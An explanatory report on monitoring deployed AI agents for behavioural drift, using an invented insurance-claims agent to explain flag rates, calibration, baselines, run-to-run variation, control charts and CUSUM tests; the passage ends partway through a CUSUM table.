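# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI agents from flag rates and confidence scores

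## What do flag rates and confidence scores record, and what counts as drift?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls other software as needed. Insurers, banks and hospitals can use agents to screen incoming claims, payments or patients for those that need attention. A flag is the agent's decision to mark a case for attention, refusal or human review. Many agents also attach a confidence score to each decision, a number that estimates how likely the decision is to be right. Over weeks, the flags and scores settle into a pattern. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in that pattern, beyond its normal variation, whatever the cause.

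In an invented example, an agent reviews 1,000 home insurance claims a day. It flags 8% of claims over a 20-day pilot (20,000 claims) and 12% some months into production. The insurer cannot tell from the 12% rate alone whether the agent has got worse.

### One claim and its record

The input is a policyholder's claim for water damage from a burst pipe, with photographs and a plumber's invoice for £1,400. The agent makes tool calls, which are requests to other software, to check the policy's cover and search for earlier claims from the same address. The invoice number matches one on a claim from last year. The agent recommends holding the payment, with a confidence score of 80%, and flags the claim. Two days later a claims handler phones the plumber, who never did the job. The insurer refuses to pay, the policyholder disputes the refusal, and seven months later an ombudsman sides with the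 insurer.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a similar real system, Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for small claims over food that spoiled in a power cut. Its seven agents include one that checks the cover, one that looks for a weather event matching the claim, and one that looks for signs of fraud. An audit agent summarises the results for an employee, who decides on payment. Everything before the employee's review takes less than five minutes. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that potential rejections go to experienced handlers, and that management dashboards compare the AI outputs with actual claim outcomes.

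Such a comparison has to wait for the outcomes. In the invented example, the insurer learns the following about the claims of a single day:

| | 80 flagged claims | 920 unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Input, tool calls, score, recommendation | Within minutes | Within minutes |
| Verdict of a human reviewer | After some days | Never, unless the insurer checks a sample |
| Eventual outcome | After months, if the policyholder disputes the decision | Rarely |

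*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its confirmed outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, where the bank waits for customers to report charges they did not make, and months to years in insurance claims. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST. It lists the lack of good ground truth, meaning verified right answers, among the barriers to monitoring.

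Many outcomes never arrive at all, because the decision itself prevents anyone from observing them. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a selection bias in which past decisions conceal what would have happened in some cases. The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. If a defendant stays in jail until the trial, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

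Fraud investigators have time for only a limited number of alerts, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, and the bank learns about fraud among the other transactions only if a customer notices and reports it. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), frauds are confirmed quickly, while most genuine transactions count as genuine only after a fixed period. Early figures will therefore overstate the proportion of fraud.

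Insurers are arguably worse placed than banks to find out which of their decisions were wrong, because a policyholder who has collected on an inflated claim has no reason to report it, while a cardholder has every reason to report a strange payment. People whose claims are wrongly refused have a reason to complain, but few do. In US health insurance, KFF's *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023* puts the denial rate for in-network care on the federal marketplace at 19%, and KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* gives the same figure for 2024. MedCity News (2025) reported KFF's finding that patients appeal fewer than 1% of denials and that insurers uphold 56% of those appealed. People who appeal are not a random sample, so these figures don't give an error rate for the rest.

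When operators don't have the right answers to check a model against, they rely on data that is available immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that operators use shifts in the inputs and in the model's predictions as proxies for its performance. Some also track confidence scores for this purpose.

### The basic rates

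Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that somebody knew the truth about every claim. A claim deserves a flag if the insurer should not pay it as filed. An average day in the pilot then looks like this:

| | Deserves a flag | Does not deserve a flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The flag rate is the share of cases that the agent flags in a given period, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. Prevalence is the share of cases that deserve a flag, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine learning, is the share of deserving cases that the agent flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of undeserving cases that the agent flags, here 40 of 950, or 4.2%. Some authors prefer specificity, which is 100% minus this rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved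 the flag, here 40 of 80, or 50%.

Accuracy alone is of limited use, because an agent that never flagged anything would score 95%. This agent also scores 95%, deciding 950 of the 1,000 claims correctly.

Of these figures, the insurer can read only the flag rate directly off its log. Precision requires verdicts on the flagged claims, which reviewers supply within days. Sensitivity requires somebody to find the 10 bad claims among the 920 that nobody reviewed. Precision is thus the easiest measure of quality to obtain, but *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) emphasises that it changes with prevalence even when the model separates good cases from bad exactly as well as before. If prevalence in the example doubled to 10%, with sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged, precision would rise from 50% to 68%.

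Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If the agent gives 500 decisions the same 80% confidence it gave the burst-pipe claim, about 400 of them should prove right. If only 300 do, the scores are too high. However the scores are produced, checking their calibration requires knowing whether the decisions were right, and that information arrives as late as it does for every other measure that depends on outcomes.

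### Three kinds of dataset shift

Researchers who study classifiers (models that sort cases into classes) have names for the ways incoming cases can change. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but a case with given contents is as likely to deserve a flag as before. For example, the insurer might start selling policies on a stormy coast and receive more claims for roof damage. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, prevalence changes, but the cases within each class look the same as before. A gang might stage twice as many burst pipes and submit the same kind of recycled invoices. In concept shift, the right answer changes for cases with the same contents. If the insurer rewrites its policies to exclude slow leaks, a slow-leak claim that it would have paid in March deserves a flag in April.

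Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, because label shift also changes how strongly a given piece of evidence indicates a class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a cough, which becomes a much stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before. In the scheme of *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the cases in each class keep their appearance under label shift but not under concept shift. The paper considers concept shift the hardest kind for any model, since no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the right answer.

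Concept shift can also be the hardest to notice. According to Solozobov, covariate shift shows up in the inputs and label shift partly does, but detecting concept shift, which he calls real concept drift, requires outcomes. He injected artificial shifts into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and tried to detect them without using outcomes. His combined indicators caught every covariate shift but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a motive to cause this kind of drift by making bad transactions resemble good ones.

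Authors use terms differently, and "label drift" is especially ambiguous. Naveed and colleagues use it in one place for a shift in the model's predictions and in another for a shift in the true labels. In the claims example, these would be a change in the flag rate and a change in prevalence. The distinction matters because one can change without the other.

### Why an agent is not a fixed classifier

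All three kinds of shift are changes in the cases, which are all that can change if nobody retrains the classifier. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it classifies about 0.1% of patients as positive, then one week in January it classifies 5% as positive. Since the model is fixed, they reason, the patients must have changed.

The insurer cannot reason this way about its 12%, because an agent consists of a model, a prompt (its standing instructions), tools and often a memory of earlier work, each of which can change separately. A provider can change the model without notice by putting a new version behind an old name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour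 in long conversations had reversed. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists prompt edits, safety patches and new tools as other sources of change.

Stored memories can change an agent's behaviour even when no developer has edited the agent. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared several models' tool calls with no stored memories, neutral memories and biased memories, over five trials each. In every model, tool calls were worse with biased memories than with neutral ones. A claims agent that stores notes on past cases might therefore treat the same invoice differently in June than in January.

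An unchanged language model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, in which asking the same version a second time produced a different answer at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Some of the difference between two runs is therefore noise and does not count as drift.

### Four causes of a shifted record

Rao and colleagues quote a paper's observation that, with agents, "both the agents and the operational environment are subject to change". If we include measurement errors, a shift in the record can have four causes, and several may operate at once.

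Sometimes the environment changes and the agent handles the change correctly. The gang with the recycled invoices raises prevalence to about 10%, and the agent, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate as in the pilot, now flags about 12% of claims. The flag rate can also fall while the agent keeps working correctly. According to Allianz, claims for spoiled food surge after natural catastrophes, and a wave of small, honest claims would lower the share of bad ones.

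*Loss of fit* occurs when an unchanged agent makes more errors because its environment has changed in ways it handles less well. Suppose that the region's plumbers adopt a new billing app, which restarts every customer's invoice numbers at 1. Honest invoices now match the numbers on old claims, and the agent flags them by the same logic that caught the forged one. This could also raise the flag rate to 12%, but all the extra flags would be mistaken. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "model drift" for cases like this, in which a change in the data changes the model's expected error. The paper notes that many shifts don't increase the error, for example when the new cases are clear-cut and the model already gets them right.

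"Has the environment changed, or has the agent's logic degraded?" is a poor question because it overlooks loss of fit, in which the environment has changed and the decisions have got worse, but the agent still treats any given claim exactly as it did in the pilot. Restoring last month's version would therefore achieve nothing.

*Agent change* occurs when an agent decides the same case differently because its model, instructions, tools or memory have changed. This happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in spring 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, according to The Decoder. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes a bug that cleared the reasoning on every turn instead. An instruction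 to write less, added on April 16, reduced code quality. The models themselves were not at fault. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's internal tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language model systems safely, measures change in an agent as the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or escalating to a person. The paper treats these requests as cases to inspect, not necessarily as failures, since the update may well have improved the outcomes.

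In a *measurement change*, the recorded figures move although the agent and its cases stay the same. For example, the insurer's software team might start counting requests for missing documents as flags. The logged rate would then jump from 8% to 12% overnight, with no change in how policyholders are treated. Prati and de Faria describe a subtler example. On a day with no verified cases of some rare type, the sensitivity for that type is zero divided by zero. Many programs report this as 0% or 100% by default, so the dashboard shows a change that never happened.

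Bugs in the software around the agent can change either the measurements or the agent's decisions. A fault that garbles the log after the agent has decided is a measurement change, but one that garbles the invoice before the agent reads it will change the decisions themselves and affect policyholders.

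## How is a baseline set during a pilot?

A baseline is a record of an agent's decisions and scores, including how much they normally vary, that the operator later compares with production behaviour. The insurer in the invented example knows that its agent flagged 8% of claims in the pilot. That figure alone does not show which kinds of claim the agent flagged, how much the rate varied from day to day, or how often the flags were right.

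Operators have no settled procedure for recording all this. At the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants asked "Were performance baselines established?" and wanted agreed deviation thresholds, the limits beyond which a shift triggers a review or correction. They also raised the lack of ground truth mentioned earlier. The three workshops were held online in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at the largest. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250. The organisers took notes instead of recording, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The passage on baselines is based only on participants' remarks and cites no study. It is good evidence that practitioners see a problem, but it doesn't show how many deployed agents lack a baseline.

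### Recording the agent and its decisions

The insurer first fixes the agent's version and records it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, lists what identifies a deployed agent, including the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the access rights, the hosting environment, and the time at which this configuration was in force. For a claims agent, the record should also contain the full prompt and any cut-off score above which the agent flags a claim.

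If the agent looks up past decisions, the insurer needs a dated copy of those too. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave seven models refund, warranty and claim requests, each with three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from denial to approval raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The largest Claude and GPT models showed no such effect. All the requests were close calls, so the effect on ordinary claims is probably smaller.

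The log should record every decision with its time, case type, tool calls, score and recommendation. Runs that never reach a decision need their own category. *ARIA* (2026), an agent framework for testing car infotainment systems, ran six scenarios five times each. Runs that reached a verdict agreed with one another, and most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error. If the insurer's software counted such runs as "not flagged", a technical fault would look like a falling flag rate.

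The insurer then breaks the flag rate down by case type, weekday and user group, because the total alone can't show whether a change comes from the agent or from the mix of claims. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 daily claims are for water damage, of which the agent flags 5%, and 300 are for theft, of which it flags 15%. The agent then flags 35 + 45 = 80 claims, or 8%. If 300 claims were for water damage and 700 for theft, it would flag 15 + 105 = 120 claims, or 12%, while treating each kind of claim exactly as before.

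Accuracy can differ between case types as much as flag rates do. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,780 insurance claims, the model Kimi-K2.6 correctly decided whether to pay 86.8% of car claims but only 69.9% of medical claims.

### Reviews, reference cases and tolerances

People should review random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims. The insurer needs the flagged sample to estimate precision and both samples to estimate sensitivity. The unflagged sample has to be large because bad claims are so rare in that group.

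Reviewers should not see the agent's recommendation before they reach their own. Yao and colleagues' three annotators worked from the written policy alone and did not know which answer the case writers had intended. Two people should judge some of the claims independently, because reviewers make mistakes too. The pairs of claims experts who checked *InsClaimBench* agreed about 91% of the time, so even a good agent can be expected to disagree with a reviewer sometimes.

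The insurer also sets aside some of the pilot's claims as a reference set, a fixed collection that it will give to the agent again at intervals. The set should contain borderline claims as well as clear ones. Nobody should use it to improve the prompt, because the agent may then improve only on these claims.

Last, the insurer writes down its tolerances before launch, because once the flag rate stands at 12%, it is easy to find reasons to accept it. Hsu and colleagues recommend setting minimum acceptable results before any test runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot into production. The insurer might commit to investigating if the flag rate for any large claim type stays more than 1.5 points from its baseline for two weeks,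 or if precision drops below 40%. These numbers are invented, and real ones should reflect the consequences of drift, such as the extra work for reviewers, who get 10 more claims a day for every additional point. A tolerance defines how large a change matters to the insurer, unlike control limits, which define how large a change chance could produce.

### How many cases, and how many days?

A measured flag rate differs from the agent's true rate by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 8%:

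| Cases | Expected flags | Standard error | Rates that about 95% of such samples would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 6.1 points | 0% to 20% |
| 200 | 16 | 1.9 points | 4% to 12% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.9 points | 6.3% to 9.7% |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 0.2 points | 7.6% to 8.4% |

A pilot of twenty cases is nearly useless for setting a baseline, because the agent would flag nothing in about one such pilot in five. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, and this is also true within each subgroup. A claim type with only 200 cases in the pilot has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, however large the whole pilot is.

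The formula assumes the claims are independent, but claims from the same day were made in the same weather and perhaps by the same fraudsters. Suppose the underlying flag rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the 20-day average is then about 0.4 points, twice the figure in the table. If the insurer had collected its 20,000 claims on two busy days, the standard error would be about 1.1 points.

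If the insurer works five days a week, 20 working days contain only four Mondays. A pilot in June can't show how the agent will handle burst-pipe claims in January, no matter how many claims it covers. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting an agent's metrics, including the distribution of confidence scores, for two to four weeks. But its *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends data that covers peak periods, quiet periods and seasonal variation, and four weeks is too short to capture seasonal variation. The insurer could partly fill the gap by running last winter's claims through the agent, if the tools can return what they would have returned at the time.

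### A 20-interaction baseline and the Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses a far shorter baseline, consisting of the first 20 interactions in a workflow. The paper is about systems of several cooperating agents. It compares later behaviour with the baseline through an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
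|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 30% | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 25% | Choice of tools, order of tools, values passed to them |
| Coordination between agents | 25% | Agreement, messages needed per handover, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 20% | Output length, new types of error, human interventions |

Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. With a looser threshold of 0.85, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifted workflows succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions.

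All of these figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath observed no deployed agents, and the simulation's own parameters determined which answers were right, so the speed of the drift depends on the model's assumptions. An insurer therefore cannot use the paper to predict when its own agent will drift. The paper's limitations section obscures the reliance on simulation by referring to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of 18 months. Some results are also partly circular. Human interventions are one of the index's 12 components, so workflows with a low index will tend to have more of them by definition.

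The baseline is also too small to estimate a flag rate reliably. With 20 cases in the baseline and 50 in the later window, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 7 points, so a rise from 8% to 12% would be indistinguishable from noise. Measures that give a number for every case, such as output length, need fewer cases to stabilise than the rate of a rare yes-or-no event. But some of Rath's workflows had only five interactions in total, fewer than the baseline requires.

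The 12 measures make a reasonable checklist, but the combined index can hide serious problems. Rath's untreated workflows started with an index of 0.94. If confidence calibration then went from the best possible score to the worst and nothing else changed, the index would fall by 0.10 to 0.84, well above the alarm level. A quarter of the weight is also given to coordination, which doesn't apply to an agent that works alone. Hsu and colleagues' design seems better because it keeps the measures separate and doesn't let a good average make up for a critical failure.

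### The same claim, different decisions

A baseline also needs an estimate of run-to-run variation, which is how much the agent's output differs when it receives the same case several times. Much of this variation comes from the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, but rounding errors and the way providers process requests in batches still cause differences.

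Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0 the ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, or about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. At temperature 0.7 nearly every answer was new. The ratio does not show how often each text occurred, so it does not support Nicholson's conclusion that gpt-4o-mini gives different outputs about a quarter of the time. It also measures only differences in wording. The prompts asked for text such as a haiku or gardening advice, so an insurer can't learn from the study how often a decision on a claim would change.

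Decisions often vary much less between runs than the text around them. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) put 100 cases to a model 1,000 times each at temperature 0.1. No decision to approve or remove changed, although the reasoning was unstable in half of the cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 office tasks 10 times on each of six models. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. An insurer should therefore compare decisions and tool calls, and ignore differences in phrasing.

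Other results are less reassuring. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models that graded answers had flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% on repeated identical inputs at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. The instability was concentrated in a few questions. At temperature 0, the less stable model was fully consistent on 22 of 29 questions but had a flip rate of 50% on one. Variation also depends on the model, so an estimate made with one model will not hold for its replacement. When *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) repeated a set of database tasks three times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93% of them, and two other models did on 78–79%.

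Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found low consistency in all of them, including the newest. Their score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and they average it over all tasks. An insurer can use the same formula with *p* as the share of runs that end in a flag. The score is 1 if all five runs reach the same decision, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do.

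To measure this in a pilot, the insurer reruns a random sample of claims several times with the production settings. It should save the tools' responses from the first run and reuse them. Otherwise the agent's search for earlier claims may find the first run's copy of the same claim and flag it as a duplicate. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) similarly classified each of 3,850 passages from UK police logs five times to distinguish firm cases from borderline ones.

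Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agent flags a claim. If it flags a claim exactly half the time, all five decisions will still match in about 6% of trials. A few runs can also make a claim look borderline when the agent usually decides it the same way. Yao and colleagues selected 65 requests as close calls because DeepSeek had approved them in one, two or three of four runs. In 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25% and 75%. This is expected, because a request that a model approves 90% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of at least one denial in four runs. Claims that look borderline should therefore get more repeats than the rest.

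The standard error of the ordinary flag rate already includes run-to-run variation, because the formula covers every reason why one claim gets a flag and another doesn't. Run-to-run variation matters when the agent sees the same claims twice. Suppose that the agent has a 50% chance of flagging each of 50 claims in a reference set of 1,000 and always decides the other 950 the same way. The standard deviation of the flag rate between runs would be about 0.35 points, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 new claims each time. Real agents can vary more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 10 times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst scores of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the variation persisted at temperature 0.

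### Why pilots mislead

Rao and colleagues point out that tests in controlled settings miss much of the variety of real use. A pilot is closer to real use, but it often has easier cases, selected users and unusually attentive reviewers.

Many operators will sensibly start a pilot with simple cases, but a baseline set on these can be too optimistic for harder ones. An insurer that piloted Kimi-K2.6 only on car claims would have expected far too much of it on medical claims. Simple cases also make an agent look more consistent than it is. In *ARIA*, scenarios that took one to three steps had the same outcome in every run, while outcomes varied in those with more than seven steps.

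The people in a pilot may be unusual as well. If the insurer starts with customers who volunteer to file through a new app, they might submit fewer bad claims than other customers. The flag rate would then rise at launch even though the agent's behaviour had not changed. Fraudsters also have not had time during the pilot to learn what the agent overlooks.

Reviewers are probably most careful during a pilot. Hsu and colleagues cite a long line of research on how people who supervise a competent automated system become slow and start to approve its output by reflex. In the example, reviewers confirmed 40 of the 80 daily flags in the pilot. If tired reviewers later confirmed 60 of 80, the measured precision would rise from 50% to 75% even if the agent had not improved. The baseline should therefore include figures on the reviewers, such as how long they take and how often they reject the agent's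 proposal. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally planting wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch, and blocking those proposals before they take effect.

One remedy is to run the agent in the background on all claims while staff decide them as before. This avoids selecting cases and users, but it can't show how staff will behave once they rely on the agent. Another is to record a second baseline from the first weeks of production, as AWS recommends, because actual performance may differ from what the operator saw before release. The insurer should still keep the pilot's figures, because if the launch caused a fault, a baseline recorded afterwards would include the fault as normal behaviour. This could happen if, for example, a live database returns dates in a different format from the test version.

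### Fixed and rolling baselines

A baseline fixed at deployment becomes outdated as customers, prices and policies change. AWS, which sells monitoring tools, warns that such a baseline will eventually make every day look abnormal. It recommends a rolling baseline, which operators recalculate from recent data weekly for agents still under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

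A rolling baseline has the opposite weakness, because it shifts along with a slow decline and hides it. Suppose the flag rate climbs from 8% to 12% over 40 weeks, by 0.1 points a week, and the insurer compares each week's 5,000 claims with those of the previous four weeks. The expected difference is always 0.25 points, about half its standard error, so the comparison would probably never raise a justified alarm. Against the fixed pilot baseline, the gap reaches 2 points after 20 weeks, more than four times its standard error.

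The insurer should therefore keep both. The rolling baseline is good for catching sudden changes, such as a faulty update, without raising an alarm over every gradual change in the business. The fixed baseline shows how far the agent has drifted since someone last checked its decisions carefully. The insurer should leave weeks under investigation out of the rolling baseline until it knows what happened, or a month-long fault will start to count as normal. After a year, the insurer can also compare each month with the same month of the previous year.

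The insurer should replace the fixed baseline only deliberately, and should record the reason. The clearest reason is a planned change to the agent. Hsu and colleagues list changes that ordinarily void earlier evidence about an agent, including a new area of use, more consequential actions, the removal of an important safeguard, and a change of model or software that could alter the tested behaviour. Before switching versions, the insurer can run both on the same claims to learn how much of any later jump is due to the update. If the definition of a measure changes, recalculating the old figures under the new definition may be enough.

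A changed environment justifies a new baseline only once reviewers have confirmed that the agent handles the new cases correctly. In the earlier example of the plumbers' billing app, adopting 12% as the new baseline would stop the alarm while policyholders with honest claims kept waiting for their money. As a further safeguard, Hsu and colleagues mention letting the evidence expire after a set number of days unless somebody renews it.

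## When is a change in the flag rate more than chance?

An unchanged agent working on unchanged kinds of claim would still flag a different number every day. To judge whether 12% is more than chance, the insurer has to work out how much the rate varies by chance and allow for how often it checks. AWS recommends control charts and change-point detection for this. Factories and hospitals used both long before anyone monitored AI agents, and most of the evidence about them comes from mathematics, simulation and medicine. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, of which only nine evaluate it in live production. An alarm is only a reason to investigate, because a shift can have any of the four causes described earlier.

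### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart plots a rate period by period, with a line at the baseline and a limit on either side. The usual limits lie three standard errors from the baseline *p*. For *n* cases per period, they are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With a baseline of 8% and 1,000 claims a day, the standard error is 0.86 points and the limits are about 5.4% and 10.6%. For a working week of 5,000 claims, the limits are about 6.85% and 9.15%. By chance alone, a point falls outside such limits 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 checks, according to *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks*. A single day with 120 flags (12%) is 4.7 standard errors above the baseline, which is enough to trigger an alarm on this chart.

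Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the true rate rose to 9%, the daily rate would cross its upper limit on fewer than 5% of days, so the insurer would wait more than 20 working days on average to detect the rise. With the weekly chart, the wait would be about 14 working days because the limits are narrower. The daily chart is better for a large rise because the insurer doesn't have to wait until the end of the week.

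Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, calculated the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms for hospitals. At a baseline of 10%, a chart with one point for every 30 patients took 270 patients on average to detect a rise to 15%, and gave a false alarm every 2,190 patients. With 500 patients per point, detection took 1,000 patients and false alarms came every 94,500.

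Operators can make a chart more sensitive by adding rules. Neuburger and colleagues' version also raises an alarm if two out of three consecutive points lie more than two standard errors from the baseline, or if eight in a row lie on the same side of it. These rules help detect small, lasting shifts but cause more false alarms. Many organisations use charts without any limits. The paper cites a review of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards, which found that only 6% of the charts showed the role of chance.

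### When days differ by more than chance

Claims from the same day are not independent, so the daily rate usually varies more than the formula predicts. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and it matters most when each period contains many cases, because the calculated limits are then very narrow.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an extreme example from English emergency departments, which saw about 280,000 patients a week. Over 20 weeks, the share of patients seen within four hours stayed between 94.6% and 96.2%. The standard limits are only about 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, so 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. A chart based on the actual differences between successive weeks shows nothing unusual.

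Suppose that the insurer's daily flag rates in the pilot had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, sampling error included. The limits then change as follows:

| Chart | Standard deviation | Three-standard-deviation limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, chance alone | 0.86 points | 5.4% to 10.6% |
| Daily, as observed | 1.5 points | 3.5% to 12.5% |
| Weekly, chance alone | 0.38 points | 6.85% to 9.15% |
| Weekly, as observed, if days are independent | 0.67 points | 6.0% to 10.0% |

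An insurer that kept the narrow daily limits would get a false alarm about every 12 days instead of every 370. With the wider limits, a single day at 12% no longer triggers an alarm. But if the rate stays at 12%, more than a third of days will exceed the 12.5% limit, so an alarm should come within about three days. A full week at 12% is also far outside the weekly limits.

If the number of claims varies a lot between days, one pair of limits won't fit them all. The P′ chart, which the quality engineer David Laney introduced in 2002, widens each day's ordinary limits by a common factor. To find the factor, the insurer divides each day's distance from the baseline by that day's standard error, averages the absolute differences between successive results, and divides that average by 1.128. In the example, the factor would be about 1.75. If there is no extra variation, the factor is close to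 1 and the chart looks like the ordinary one, which is why Laney recommends the P′ chart as a default. *The I′-chart* also recommends it, along with a related chart, when counts are high.

Wider limits make real changes harder to detect, so the insurer should first remove any variation it can predict. If Mondays always bring more theft claims, it should compare Mondays with Mondays. Also, 20 days give only a rough estimate of normal variation. With an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true one could easily be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2, which would put the upper daily limit between 11.4% and 14.6%. The insurer should recalculate the limits once it has a few months of production data that reviewers have found sound.

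Continually recalculating a control chart's baseline can hide slow drift. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated groups of agents that learn from their surroundings. Charts with fixed baselines raised alarms over legitimate learning, while charts with adaptive baselines missed agents that turned against the group slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off, but their evidence is limited to simulations and a theoretical argument about adaptive charts.

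### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A control chart tests each point separately, so it ignores the combined evidence when several points in a row are slightly high. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence instead.

The test compares two hypotheses, here a flag rate of 8% and one of 12%. A flag is 0.12/0.08 = 1.5 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. A non-flag is 0.88/0.92 = 0.957 times as likely. To combine the evidence from many claims one would multiply these ratios, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

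- for each flag, add ln(1.5) = 0.405
- for each non-flag, subtract 0.044, because ln(0.957) = −0.044
- if the total would fall below zero, set it to zero
- raise an alarm when the total reaches a set level, such as 5

About nine non-flags cancel out one flag. The floor at zero keeps the running sum from going negative during a long quiet period, so later flags don't have to offset a negative sum before they can trigger an alarm.

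While the true rate is 8%, the total falls by an average of 0.0085 per claim (0.08 × 0.405 − 0.92 × 0.044). At 12% it rises by an average of 0.0095 per claim, so it takes about 5/0.0095 ≈ 520 claims, or about half a day, to reach 5 after the change. The actual average is a little shorter because the floor cuts off some downward movements.

A higher level delays the alarm slightly and makes false alarms much rarer. If claims are independent, the approximate figures are:

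| Alarm level | Claims needed after a rise to 12% | Average claims between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 310 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 520 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 730 | 150,000 |
| 9 | 940 | 1.1 million |

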